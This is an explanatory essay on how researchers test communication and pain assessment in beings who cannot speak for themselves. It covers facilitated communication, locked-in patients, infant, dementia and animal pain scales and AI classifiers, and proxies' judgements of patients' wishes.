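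The study also had no independent check like the weather in the horse study, because nobody recorded whether a dog that pressed "outside" needed to go out. Researchers could create such a check by shutting a dog's toys behind a gate on some days, without telling the person who records the presses, and seeing whether the dog presses "play" more often on those days. Bastos and colleagues call for controlled experiments in which the situation should change what the dog presses. UC San Diego's *Dogs Use Two-Word Button Combos to Communicate, Study Shows* went further than the evidence by quoting Rossano as saying that dogs press buttons "purposefully to express their desires and needs". The paper itself leaves open what the dogs understand.

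Both studies have ties to the manufacturer. One author of the comprehension experiment worked at FluentPet. In the study of 152 dogs, one author worked for CleverPet, the company behind FluentPet, two had consulted for it, and the data came from its app. Scientific American reports that the researchers do not take funding from FluentPet. These ties matter less for the comprehension experiment than for the 152-dog study, because the people who pressed the buttons and scored the videos did not know the right answers. An independent team should repeat the 152-dog study, since it depends on the company's customers and app.

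### Helpers who wrote the messages

Some people with autism or severe intellectual disabilities speak few words or none. In facilitated communication, a helper supports the disabled person's hand, wrist or arm while that person points to letters. *Perspective*, a 2022 defence of the method, explains that the original aim was for people to learn to type independently as helpers withdrew their support. The method spread from Australia to the United States around 1990, and people whom doctors had considered profoundly disabled suddenly seemed to write fluent sentences.

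Clinical staff at the O.D. Heck Center in New York State believed in facilitated communication and wanted to prove that it worked. According to Facilitated Communication's *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a post on a website run by opponents of the method, they chose 12 clients who seemed to type well with help, nine of whom regularly typed sentences. Each client sat beside a helper, and a screen let the researchers show the two of them different pictures. The table shows why the different pictures matter.

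| Client sees | Helper sees | Typed word if the client is the author | Typed word if the helper is the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | Cup | Cup | Cup |
| Cup | Nothing | Cup | A guess or nonsense |
| Cup | Bus | Cup | Bus |

In ordinary conversation, as in the first row, the helper usually knows the question and can guess the answer, so a correct answer doesn't show who wrote it. The third row is the most informative because each possible author would type a different word. In the results Wheeler and colleagues published in 1993, the pairs never named the client's picture when the helper saw a different one, and every correct label was for a picture the helper had seen.

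The clients had agreed to take part by typing "yes" with their helpers' support. Because the helpers had probably typed this agreement too, it mattered that the researchers had also obtained permission from parents, guardians or a committee.

Defenders objected that such tests are unnatural, make people anxious and demand an exact word from people who may have trouble finding one. They also argued that failure in a few cases does not rule out success in others. *Authorship in Facilitated Communication* (Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, 2014) reports a test designed to meet these objections. The study included all 11 children who used the method at two schools in a Finnish city, and each had used it for one to three years. The school's own speech therapist ran the sessions without screens, and the helpers closed their eyes or looked at different material. The researchers accepted misspellings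 and approximate answers.

When the helper knew what the child had seen, the typed answer was right in 81 of 100 trials. When the helper did not know, it was at least partly right in 3 of 190. In one task, children saw a picture of a sleeping rabbit while their helpers saw only the word "sleeps". Three of the typed answers described a girl sleeping, and none mentioned a rabbit. When the researcher secretly turned the keyboard face down while the helper's eyes were closed, two children turned it back over, but the others kept typing on the blank surface with the helper guiding them.

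Facilitation also hid what some children could do. One boy could write his name correctly with a pen, but with a helper whose eyes were closed, he typed "gåujy", which contained none of the letters in his name. A girl who typed nonsense with help wrote "Teddyeats honey" in Finnish when she typed alone. Four of the children sometimes resisted facilitation, in some cases by spitting or kicking. Their resistance was probably more genuine communication than the fluent sentences staff attributed to them.

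The helpers sincerely felt that the other person was leading. As with Hans's owner, their expectations shaped small movements that they did not notice. This is called the ideomotor effect, and it also moves the pointer on a Ouija board when nobody believes they are pushing it. A helper's sincerity is therefore no evidence that the messages are genuine.

Some researchers still defend the method. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* reports that facilitated texts generally show the linguistic style of both the user and the helper, and suggests that they write together. But the analysis cannot show who contributed which part of a sentence. Faure, Legou and Gepner (2021), in *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, used motion sensors to look for the user's contribution in one case, but acknowledged that most controlled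 studies had failed to confirm that users wrote the messages. Even if the user contributes something, that is not enough when the message is an accusation of a crime or consent to surgery.

The danger is clearest when people treat typed words as consent. Anna Stubblefield, a philosophy professor at Rutgers University, used facilitated communication with a severely disabled man and believed he had typed his agreement to sex. A jury convicted her of sexual assault in 2015. An appeals court overturned the verdict in 2017 because the trial judge had excluded evidence about the method, and in 2018 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. The Facilitated Communication website lists the case among the method's harms.

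### The dispute over letterboards

In newer methods, such as Spelling to Communicate and the Rapid Prompting Method, the helper holds up a board of letters, gives prompts and reads out what the speller points to, but usually does not touch the speller. Supporters see the lack of touch as an important difference. Critics reply that a helper can still unknowingly move the board slightly towards an expected letter or choose which of several touches to count.

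The supporters' best evidence comes from the psychologist Vikram Jaswal and his colleagues. In 2020, they put eye trackers on nine autistic people who used letterboards and found that the users usually looked at the next letter before pointing to it. Critics objected that a helper held the board and that the study did not test what happened when the helper did not know the answer. In 2024, Jaswal's team asked 31 autistic people who spoke little or not at all to tap flashing letters on a tablet. They tapped faster when the letters spelled a sentence they had just heard than when the sequence was meaningless. This suggests that many such people know more about spelling than others assume, but it does not show who writes the messages on a letterboard.

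Supporters say people should presume competence, and that demanding proof of authorship from someone with a disability is insulting and stressful. Many parents believe spelling has let them know their child for the first time. Critics answer that testing authorship protects the speller, because without a test a family may follow a helper's wishes for years and neglect methods the child could use alone. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), which represents speech therapists, advised against both facilitated communication and the Rapid Prompting Method in 2018.

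The argument has become more political in 2026. Allen's *MAHA's Treatments for Autism* (2026) reports that US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s autism panel is championing spelling, while critics warn of abuse and of false claims that spellers are telepathic. The Star's *The assisted spelling technique* (2026) describes a method that gives families hope but has not convinced scientists. Critics have also come under attack. Facilitated Communication's *Dispatch from this year's American Speech-Language-Hearing Association Convention in Indianapolis* responds to accusations that ASHA gave a platform to four activists without suitable credentials.

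The supporters are right that someone who cannot speak may still understand a great deal. That makes it more important to find out whose words are on the board. One test is to show the speller a picture while the helper is out of the room. It takes little effort and need not be hostile, and a family can repeat it on good days, with familiar people and easy questions. Nerves could explain one failure, but they are a poor explanation if the speller keeps failing when the helper does not know the answer and does well when the helper does.

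### Patients who seem unresponsive

For 23 years after a car crash, doctors thought Rom Houben, a Belgian man, was unconscious. In 2006, the neurologist Steven Laureys and his team found that he was conscious. In 2009, newspapers around the world quoted moving messages that he had apparently typed with a speech therapist supporting his hand. Laureys's team then showed or told him 15 objects and words while the therapist was out of the room. Der Spiegel reported in February 2010 that none of the typed answers was right, which meant that the therapist had unknowingly been making up his words.

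Brain imaging can let a patient answer questions without moving or relying on a helper's hand. *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* (Monti et al., 2010) reports scans of 54 patients who showed little or no sign of awareness. The researchers asked each patient to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking around a familiar place. These two tasks activate different parts of the brain, and five patients produced the right pattern on request. The researchers then asked one of the five six yes-or-no questions about his life, with tennis meaning "yes" and walking meaning "no". He heard only the neutral word "answer" before each response, so the cue could not have produced the difference.

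His brain activity matched the correct answer to five questions and showed no clear response to the sixth. Someone guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time (1 in 32), and would also have had to produce a recognisable pattern each time. Other people could check the answers against the facts of his life, as they could against the weather in the horse study.

A larger study, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien and colleagues, 2024), suggests that hidden awareness is fairly common. Researchers at six centres tested patients with brain scans, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, or both. Of 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25%) showed through their brain activity that they were following instructions. These patients were at specialist research centres, so the proportion among all unresponsive patients may differ.

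The researchers also tested 112 patients who could visibly follow commands, and detected a response in only 43 of them (38%). Some of the other 62% may have been asleep or tired, and imagining tennis repeatedly for several minutes is harder than moving a finger once. Because the test misses so many patients who can follow commands, a negative result is weak evidence that a patient is unaware.

An analysis of brain signals can also find answers that are not there. In 2017, Ujwal Chaudhary, Niels Birbaumer and colleagues reported that they had communicated with four people with motor neurone disease who were completely locked in, unable to make any reliable movement, even with their eyes. The researchers asked yes-or-no questions and measured blood oxygen in the brain by shining light through the scalp. They reported about 70% accuracy on questions with known answers, and said the patients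 had also expressed a positive attitude to life.

The computer scientist Martin Spüler reanalysed the data and found no evidence that the answers were better than chance. In 2019, Germany's main research funding agency, the DFG, found Birbaumer and Chaudhary guilty of scientific misconduct, partly because their records of the sessions were incomplete. *PLOS Biology* retracted the paper the same year, but Birbaumer stood by the results. The results could have affected life-and-death decisions, because these patients depend on ventilators and relatives may want to know whether a patient wishes to go on living.

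Completely locked-in patients may still have things to say, despite the retraction. In 2022, Chaudhary, Birbaumer and a larger team described a man with electrodes implanted in his brain who had learned to change the firing of his nerve cells by listening to a tone. He used this to accept or reject letters, at about one letter a minute, and spelled out requests to his carers and messages to his family, though he could not do so every day. Whole sentences are stronger evidence of communication than a series of yes-or-no answers, because random signals would very rarely produce a sentence.

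If a yes-or-no system has a true accuracy of 70%, asking the same question five times and taking the majority answer would raise accuracy to about 84%, and asking 11 times would raise it to about 92%, provided the errors were independent. Repetition would not help if the patient had misunderstood the question. If the system was working at chance, the majority answer would still be right only half the time, but all five answers would occasionally agree and look convincing.

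Doctors can measure a system's accuracy only by asking questions whose answers they already know, such as what the patient's sister is called. They should include some of these in every session because a patient's alertness changes. They cannot check the answer to "Are you in pain?" in the same way, but correct answers to the known questions are a good reason to take it seriously. If the patient gets the known questions wrong, the doctors still need to look for other signs of pain and try again another day.

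## Measuring pain and distress without self-report

A patient who cannot report pain may still grimace, groan or pull away. Clinicians and vets score such signs on observational scales, and engineers have trained software to do some of the scoring. All of them have to decide which signs count as evidence of pain, a judgment doctors got badly wrong with newborns for decades.

### Newborns who had surgery without anaesthesia

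The psychologist Myrtle McGraw pricked newborns with pins at Babies Hospital in New York. Well-fed, swaddled babies did not react, and babies who were awake startled all over instead of responding where she had pricked them. According to Gizmodo, McGraw assumed the startle was not a specific response to pain, and her conclusion entered medical textbooks. In a 1987 review, the Boston doctors Anand and Hickey described other arguments for the same view. Early neurological studies had concluded that newborns reacted to painful stimuli without using the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Doctors also doubted that babies with no memories of pain could interpret it as adults do.

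Signs of pain in babies were easy to miss. In the Los Angeles Times' *Researchers Study Babies' Sensitivity to Pain* (1987), Kanwaljeet Anand explained that premature babies may not flinch because their muscle tone is so poor, and that a breathing tube can silence their crying. Babies who do cry may just be cold or wet. During surgery, drugs hid most of the remaining signs. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* (Yuki, Matsunami and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1980s report in which 77% of newborns having an operation to close a blood vessel near the heart received muscle relaxants, either alone or with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. Muscle relaxants paralyse the patient, so these babies would have lain still even if they were in pain.

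Historians of the practice disagree about how much doctors doubted that newborns felt pain. According to *Fetal Pain*, clinicians cited the risks of opiates rather than evidence that babies were insensitive. But Ronald Poland, who chaired the American Academy of Pediatrics' committee on newborns, told the Los Angeles Times that many doctors believed the part of the brain that responds to pain was less developed in infants (*Painkillers Recommended for Surgery on Premature Babies*). The two reasons probably reinforced each other, because a doctor who doubts that a baby feels much pain has little reason to give it a drug that might stop its breathing.

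In a doctoral thesis at Oxford, *Metabolic and endocrine effects of surgery and anaesthesia in the human newborn* (1985), Anand measured hormones in 29 newborns and reported that they had larger but shorter stress responses to surgery than adults do. In *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987), Anand and colleagues gave 16 premature babies nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, and also gave eight of them the opioid fentanyl. The eight without fentanyl had significantly larger hormonal responses, and had circulatory and metabolic complications afterwards. Their randomised trial of the anaesthetic gas halothane in 36 newborns gave similar results.

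Anand and Hickey later studied 45 newborns having heart surgery. They gave 30 of them deep anaesthesia with high doses of opioids, then continued the opioids for another 24 hours, and gave the other 15 lighter anaesthesia. Four of the 15 died, and none of the 30 did. If the treatments had been equally safe, all four deaths would have fallen in the smaller group less than 1% of the time.

These small trials showed that newborns recovered better with proper anaesthesia, which doctors could check without knowing what the babies felt. They did not prove that newborns feel pain, because stress hormones can rise without any conscious feeling. Yuki and colleagues also describe later work that questioned the very high doses.

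In September 1987, the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended general anaesthesia for operations on babies wherever possible. Later research weakened the argument that babies don't remember pain. Harvard Medical School's *The Long Life of Early Pain* describes studies in Toronto in which boys circumcised without pain relief reacted more strongly to needles up to six months later. Practice has changed less for minor procedures. *Skin-to-skin contact* reports that newborns in intensive care undergo an estimated 10 to 18 painful procedures a day, and that some units still perform most of them without anaesthesia.

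### Building a scale item by item

In the early 1980s, nurses in newborn intensive care asked the Canadian researcher Celeste Johnston for a way to measure babies' pain, according to National Geographic's *Why it's so hard to treat pain in infants*. Researchers have since built many pain scales from signs that change during painful events. The table compares the revised Premature Infant Pain Profile (PIPP-R), the Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia scale (PAINAD) and the Feline Grimace Scale, which Marina Evangelista and colleagues published in 2019.

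| | PIPP-R | PAINAD | Feline Grimace Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Bulging brow, squeezed eyes, deeper furrow from nose to mouth | Facial expression | Ears, narrowed eyes, tense muzzle, whiskers |
| Voice and posture | None | Groaning or crying, body language | Head position |
| Bodily function | Heart rate, blood oxygen | Breathing | None |
| Other items | Prematurity, sleep or wakefulness | Whether comforting helps | None |
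| Points per item | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Maximum | 21 | 10 | 10 |
| Common threshold | 7 for moderate pain | 2 for pain | 4 for considering painkillers |

For the PIPP-R, researchers typically film the baby for 15 seconds before a procedure and 30 seconds after it. They score each facial movement by how long it lasts, and heart rate and blood oxygen by how far they change from their starting level. They also add points if the baby is premature or asleep, because such babies react less to the same event. In the original 1996 version, those points counted even if the baby did not react, so a very premature baby in quiet sleep could start with a score of six. The trial protocol *The influence of skin-to-skin contact on Cortical Activity during Painful procedures* explains that the 2012 revision changed the scoring to prevent this.

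An adjustment that works on average can still distort a particular comparison. *Kangaroo mother care diminishes pain from heel lance in very preterm neonates* tested whether holding babies skin to skin reduced their pain when a nurse pricked their heel for blood. In earlier studies, holding babies this way had put almost all of them into quiet sleep. The original scale added points to sleeping babies' pain scores, so it would understate any benefit of holding them.

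PAINAD, an observational pain scale, takes about two minutes to complete. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* counts a PAINAD score of 2 out of 10 as pain, and a patient can reach that score on a single item. A grieving woman who can't be consoled would score 2 even if she were not in pain. A low threshold misses fewer people in pain, but it also flags more people who are frightened or lonely.

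People score pain in cats mainly from the face, and do not rate how easily the cat can be consoled. A cat in pain tends to flatten its ears outwards, narrow its eyes, tense its muzzle and lower its head. The rater gives each sign 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is moderate or uncertain and 2 if it is obvious. Sleepy cats also narrow their eyes, so the rater should wait until the cat is awake.

### Testing a scale without the right answer

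Researchers usually start by checking whether different raters give the same score. Agreement is high for these scales. The trial protocol *Laser Acupuncture at Large Intestine 4 Compared with Oral Glucose Administration* cites coefficients of 0.93 to 0.96 for the PIPP, where 1 is perfect, and Evangelista and colleagues reported 0.89 for cats. A scale is of little use if raters disagree, but agreement doesn't show that the scale measures pain. Two surgeons in 1975 could have agreed perfectly that a paralysed baby showed no sign of pain, even if the baby was in pain.

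Another test is whether the score rises when something painful happens. In *Early life inflammation is associated with spinal cord excitability and nociceptive sensitivity*, researchers filmed newborns during a heel prick and during a harmless touch, and raters scored the faces without knowing which was which. Blinding matters because a rater who sees the needle expects a grimace. With dementia patients, researchers compare scores at rest and after movement, since moving makes a sore hip or shoulder hurt more.

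A higher score shows that the face responds to the event, though the baby might be startled rather than in pain. A low score is also ambiguous. Jones, Fabrizi and colleagues (2017), in *Nociceptive Cortical Activity Is Dissociated from Nociceptive Behavior in Newborn Human Infants*, recorded 56 newborns during a heel prick needed for a blood test. Only 51% of those with usable video showed the typical grimace, and 63% of those with a full PIPP score were rated as having mild or no pain. Either the prick hurt many of these babies very little, or the scale missed their pain.

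Researchers can also give a painkiller and see whether the score falls. Evangelista and colleagues filmed 35 cats in pain and 20 healthy cats. The cats in pain scored higher, and their scores fell an hour after treatment. This supports the scale, but some painkillers also make cats drowsy, which could relax the face by itself.

A trial at University College Hospital in London showed that this kind of test can be misleading. Hospitals often give newborns sugar solution before a painful procedure because it lowers their pain scores. The researchers randomly gave 59 newborns sugar solution or water before a heel prick, and neither staff nor parents knew which. They analysed brain recordings from 44 of the babies.

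| Measure | Sugar | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Average PIPP score | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| Babies whose face did not change | 7 of 20 | 0 of 24 |
| Average pain-related brain activity | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Neither brain activity nor the reflex that pulls the leg away differed significantly. The researchers concluded that sugar might not relieve pain, and that a lower score should not count as proof that it does.

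That warning is sound, but the trial does not show that sugar fails to help. It was too small to rule out a modest effect on brain activity, which is itself only an indicator of pain. Jones and colleagues, who used a similar measure, caution that nobody knows whether the size of the brain response reflects how much pain a baby feels.

They also found that stress may weaken the link between the two indicators. Among babies with low cortisol, those who grimaced more also had larger brain responses (a correlation of 0.60), but there was no clear relation among babies with high cortisol (0.14). Stressed babies had larger brain responses but did not grimace more, so a nurse watching their faces would not notice the larger response. However, each group had only about 14 babies and the margins of error overlap widely, so a larger study would need to confirm the contrast.

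### Software that scores faces and calls

Automated systems usually find a face in the picture, locate landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, and then estimate which muscles are moving or how likely the whole expression is to mean pain. *Artificial Intelligence for Infant Pain Detection* notes that newer systems for babies tend to combine faces with cries and physiological measurements.

PainChek, a phone app for people with dementia, checks for nine facial movements that can indicate pain. The carer then answers yes or no to 33 other items about the person's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body, so the score is mostly a human judgement. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional caregiver burden* analysed more than 2.1 million PainChek assessments of 89,230 nursing home residents in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Staff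 with two hours of training carried out the assessments.

In *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025) tested the PainChek app on 103 residents of US nursing homes. One rater used PainChek and another used the Abbey Pain Scale, an older observational tool, without seeing each other's results. The raters agreed in 92.7% of cases with no pain, 69.1% with mild pain, 75% with moderate pain and 83.3% with severe pain. Agreement was weakest for mild pain, where carers are most likely to need help. Two of the five authors work for PainChek.

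In October 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classified the app as a prescription device to help trained staff assess nursing home residents who have moderate to severe dementia and cannot speak. The regulation (*21 CFR 882.1472*, as published on Innolitics) allows its use only alongside other assessments, a limit that fits the evidence.

In *Evaluation of Pain in Infants of the First 100 Days of Age*, Acikgoz, Yigit and Celik (2026) recorded 1,000 newborns for a minute each in one Turkish hospital. Three researchers scored short clips on an established pain scale and agreed closely. The team used one researcher's scores as labels to train a model on pictures and sound from 800 of the babies, then tuned it on another 100. On the last 100, the model was right about whether a baby was in pain 82% of the time.

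Those 100 babies were new to the model, so this was a fairer test than one that reuses the same faces. With so few babies, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 88%. Acikgoz and colleagues do not say how many errors were missed pain and how many were false alarms. Despite the title, the oldest baby was five days old, and none was very premature or seriously ill. The researchers recommend wider use in intensive care, but they have not shown that the model works for the babies who most need such care.

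Very ill babies are also harder to film. In *NeoLoc-68*, Bin-Obaid (2026) reports that facial landmark detectors trained on adults do poorly in newborn wards, where tubes cover faces and sudden movements from pain blur the picture. The image may therefore be worst when the baby is in pain. Bin-Obaid trained a new detector partly on 1,123 hand-marked frames of newborns, but it locates facial features and does not yet measure pain.

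Few teams test a pain model at a second site. *A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data and Deep Machine Learning methods* (2025) reports that most researchers train and test on the same dataset, and that one accurate newborn model had difficulty with another. Some researchers suspect that models often learn features of a dataset rather than of pain. For example, if nurses film painful procedures under a bright lamp, a model can do well by detecting the lamp.

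Classifiers of animal pain have the same problems. Marcelo Feighelstein and colleagues (2023) tested models on 84 cats of various breeds and medical conditions at a veterinary hospital in Hannover. A model that used hand-marked facial landmarks matched the vets' pain labels about 77% of the time, and one that learned directly from the images matched them about 65% of the time. In an earlier study with more uniform cats, the two approaches were about equally accurate.

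Elodie Briefer and colleagues (2022) analysed 7,414 calls from 411 pigs, recorded from birth to slaughter. They labelled each call by its situation, counting suckling and reunion with the family as positive, and fights, castration and handling at slaughter as negative. A neural network matched these labels 91.5% of the time. An older statistical method that accounted for repeated calls from the same pig matched them 61.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

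The network may have found patterns that the older method missed. But some situations occur only in certain places, and pigs do not suckle in slaughterhouses, for example, so a network could also do well partly by recognising the echo of a building or the sound of a microphone. Testing it on farms that contributed no training data would help show which explanation is right.

### Breaking the circle

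Checking a model against the same kind of expert labels it learned from is circular. Suppose vets are right 80% of the time about whether an animal is in pain, and a model agrees with them 95% of the time. The model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 85%, depending on who is right when they disagree. A model that always agreed with the vets would be right 80% of the time, but its published accuracy would be 100%.

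Circular validation can involve several scales. *Pain Cues in People With Dementia* lists two small studies, of 40 and 34 people, that checked PainChek's predecessor against the Abbey scale, and another that checked one observational scale against four others. If raters tend to mistake fear for pain, all these scales may share the error. The same problem can extend to AI models. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment of Postoperative Pain* lists models for children alongside the pain scales their developers used.

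Briefer and colleagues avoided part of this problem by labelling pig calls by the situation that produced them rather than by how distressed they sounded. The labels still depend on assumptions about how each situation feels to a pig. Choice tests could check some of those assumptions by showing which situations pigs avoid.

| Evidence | What it can show | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters, or between observer scales | That people apply the signs consistently | Everyone may share the same mistake |
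| New individuals or a new site | That a model learned more than particular faces and rooms | The new labels may be wrong in the same way |
| Scores before and after a painful event, rated blind | That the score responds to a likely cause of pain | Fear, handling or surprise |
| A painkiller compared with a placebo | That the score responds to likely relief | The drug may only calm the face |
| Comparison with people who can report pain | That the score matches what they say | People who cannot speak may show pain differently |
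| Treatment based on the score | That acting on it helps patients | It may help for some other reason |

Only the last four kinds of evidence bring in information from outside the raters' own judgement, and they work better in combination. For example, researchers could compare animals recovering from surgery with animals that are frightened but unhurt, and give some in each group a local anaesthetic at the wound or the equivalent spot. This numbs one part of the body without making the animal drowsy. If it lowers the score after surgery but not during fright, the score is probably measuring pain.

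Treatment trials have helped in dementia care, much as they did with newborns. In Norway, Bettina Husebo and colleagues (2011) studied 352 nursing home residents with dementia and disturbed behaviour. Some units gave residents painkillers, mostly paracetamol, according to a stepwise plan, while the others continued their usual care. After eight weeks, agitation had fallen by an average of 17% in the painkiller group. Paracetamol is not a sedative, so untreated pain was probably causing some of the agitation. The trial had no placebo, however, and staff who knew which residents were getting the drugs may have seen them as calmer.

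An animal's choices can sometimes provide evidence of pain that doesn't depend on people interpreting its face. Danbury and colleagues (2000) gave lame and healthy chickens a choice between two feeds, one of which contained the painkiller carprofen. The lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than the healthy ones, and the lamer they were, the more they ate. Researchers could use the same method to test a camera system by checking whether its pain scores predict how much of the drugged feed each bird will eat.

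## Comparisons of proxies' answers with the person's own

When a patient cannot answer, doctors usually ask a proxy, someone who knows the patient well. Nobody can check the proxy's answer against the patient's, so researchers study proxies for people who can still speak for themselves. They ask the person which treatments they would want in an imagined illness, or how good their life is now. They separately ask a relative or carer the same questions, then compare the answers.

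### What relatives predict

In one of these studies, people imagined that a stroke had left them in a coma for months, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake up. They said whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped, and their relatives tried to predict their answers.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates (proxies who make treatment decisions). Across 19,526 paired answers, the surrogate's answer matched the patient's 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patient had chosen did no better than those who were simply next of kin. Pairs who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand did no better either, perhaps because such discussions are too general to settle a particular case. The same researchers' follow-up,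 *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), cites several studies in which doctors did even worse than relatives.

Whether 68% is a good score depends on how much patients agree with one another. Suppose 65% of people want resuscitation in some scenario. A surrogate who always said "yes" would be right 65% of the time without knowing anything about the patient. A surrogate who gave their own preference, if it had no connection with the patient's, would be right when both wanted resuscitation or both refused it:

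0.65² + 0.35² ≈ 0.55, or 55%

The pooled figure doesn't show how much more accurate surrogates were than such guesses. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance, which understates their accuracy if "chance" means a coin toss.

Many surrogates seem to start from their own preferences. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. The participants expected their partners to choose much as they would. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) reports a small experiment in which surrogates were less accurate when the patient risked living with a physical or mental impairment than when the patient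 risked dying.

*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019) describes a study of African-American dialysis patients and their surrogates in which only 35% of pairs had the same goals for end-of-life care. Whether a pair agreed had little to do with how confident the surrogate was, so confidence is little help in telling good predictions from bad ones. The paper also describes a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Some surrogates might therefore predict a patient's wishes correctly in a test and still decide differently in hospital.

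These results may not hold for patients who can no longer answer. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that the tests overstate surrogates' accuracy, because a relative at a bedside is under stress and may struggle to follow the medical facts. Patients' wishes also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, so a daughter who correctly remembers what her father said last year may be wrong about what he wants now. Asking patients after they recover would not fully solve this. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out that a serious illness can change people, so a recovered patient may not give the answer they would have given before falling ill.

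### How good is someone else's life?

Many people with early or moderate dementia can still rate their own quality of life, and their carers usually rate it lower. *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD)* compares ratings for 1,330 people in a European study, on a scale from 13 to 52. The people with dementia rated themselves 33.2 on average, and their carers rated them 29.8. That gap is about 9% of the scale's range, but agreement about individuals was poor, so adding 3.4 points to a carer's score would not recover the person's own rating.

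The gap between patients' and carers' ratings of the patient's quality of life grows as dementia gets worse. Schiffczyk, Romero and colleagues (2010), in *Generic quality of life assessment in dementia patients*, studied 137 patients living at home. The patients' own ratings had no clear relation to the severity of their dementia, but the lower a patient's score on a test of cognition, the more the patient's rating differed from the carer's (a correlation of −0.43). People with severe dementia may no longer notice some of their problems, or carers may see what the person has lost and assume that the person minds as much as the carers themselves would. Comparing the ratings can't show which explanation is right, because the self-rating is the standard for judging the carer's rating, and dementia may have made it less reliable.

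Carers' answers also depend on whose view they are asked to give. Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*, distinguish between asking carers how the patient would rate their own life and asking for the carers' own view of it. A son might correctly predict that his mother would call her life good, even though he thinks it is poor. If a study asked only for his own view, his disagreement with her would look like a failure to understand her.

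Different proxies for the same person also often disagree. Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing proxy rated quality of life of people living with dementia*, collected 1,056 pairs of ratings from staff and relatives in 86 English care homes and found a correlation of only 0.35. Staff gave slightly higher ratings (a median of 104 against 101), and relatives were more likely to call a resident's quality of life poor. An earlier review by the same team, *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia* (2017), had found no overall difference between staff and relatives. The two groups can give similar ratings on average and still disagree a lot about individual residents.

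Staff in the 2019 study gave higher ratings in homes with fewer staff per resident. Residents are unlikely to be better off with fewer people to look after them, so the ratings may partly reflect how well staff know residents or what staff have come to regard as normal. However, *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia* (Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues, 2020) found that home-care nurses' ratings in Japan were more closely related to patients' own answers than families' ratings were.

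Parents know their children far better than most nurses know their patients, but they have similar trouble judging what they cannot see. In a review of research on children's quality of life, Eiser and Morse (2001) found correlations above 0.5 between parents' and children's ratings of physical functioning and symptoms, but below 0.3 for emotional and social life. A later review by Upton, Lawford and Eiser (2008) found that parents tend to rate healthy children's quality of life higher than the children do, and ill children's lower.

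White-Koning and colleagues (2007) compared how 500 European children with cerebral palsy, aged 8 to 12, and their parents rated ten areas of the children's lives. The children's average ratings were higher than their parents' in eight areas. On average, 64% of pairs differed by more than half a standard deviation (half the typical spread of the children's scores). Parents under more stress gave lower ratings. But when a child reported severe pain, parents were more likely to rate the child's life as better than the child did. Raising all parents' ratings to correct for their usual pessimism would therefore increase the error for some children in severe pain.

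### Owners as judges of fear and pain

A pet cannot contradict its owner's account, so researchers compare that account with trained observers' assessments or with measurements that don't depend on opinion. Owners seem to be better at noticing what a dog does than at recognising it as fear. Blackwell, Bradshaw and Casey (2013) asked owners in a postal survey whether their dogs were afraid of noises, and about a quarter said yes. In interviews with a smaller group, the researchers asked about specific behaviour, such as trembling or hiding, and almost half of the owners described at least one typical sign of fear. The two groups were not identical, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many owners see the signs without recognising them as fear.

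Wan, Bolger and Champagne (2012) found that people with more experience of dogs were better at identifying fearful dogs, but experience made little difference for happy ones. They showed videos of dogs to more than 2,000 people and compared the viewers' interpretations with those of experts in dog behaviour. The experts could share a mistaken idea of what fear looks like, which is a risk in any test based on expert labels.

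A placebo trial provides a firmer check on judgments of pain. Conzemius and Evans (2012) studied 58 dogs with arthritis that were given a placebo in a drug trial. A plate in the floor measured how much force the dogs put through their legs, which falls when a leg is too sore to bear weight. More than half the time, owners judged that their dog had improved when the plate showed no improvement. Vets made the same mistake in about 40 to 45% of cases. The plate measures lameness, and a dog might hurt less without walking differently, but a placebo is unlikely to have had that effect on so many dogs. Hope is a more plausible explanation, as it was for the caretakers who missed signs that their parrots wanted to end a video call.

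The results for dogs and children suggest that it is better to ask proxies about behavior than about feelings. An owner might be asked whether the dog hides during fireworks rather than whether it is frightened, and a parent whether a child has stopped playing with friends rather than whether the child is lonely. Someone who knows the species or the illness can then interpret the answers.

### Predicting wishes from data

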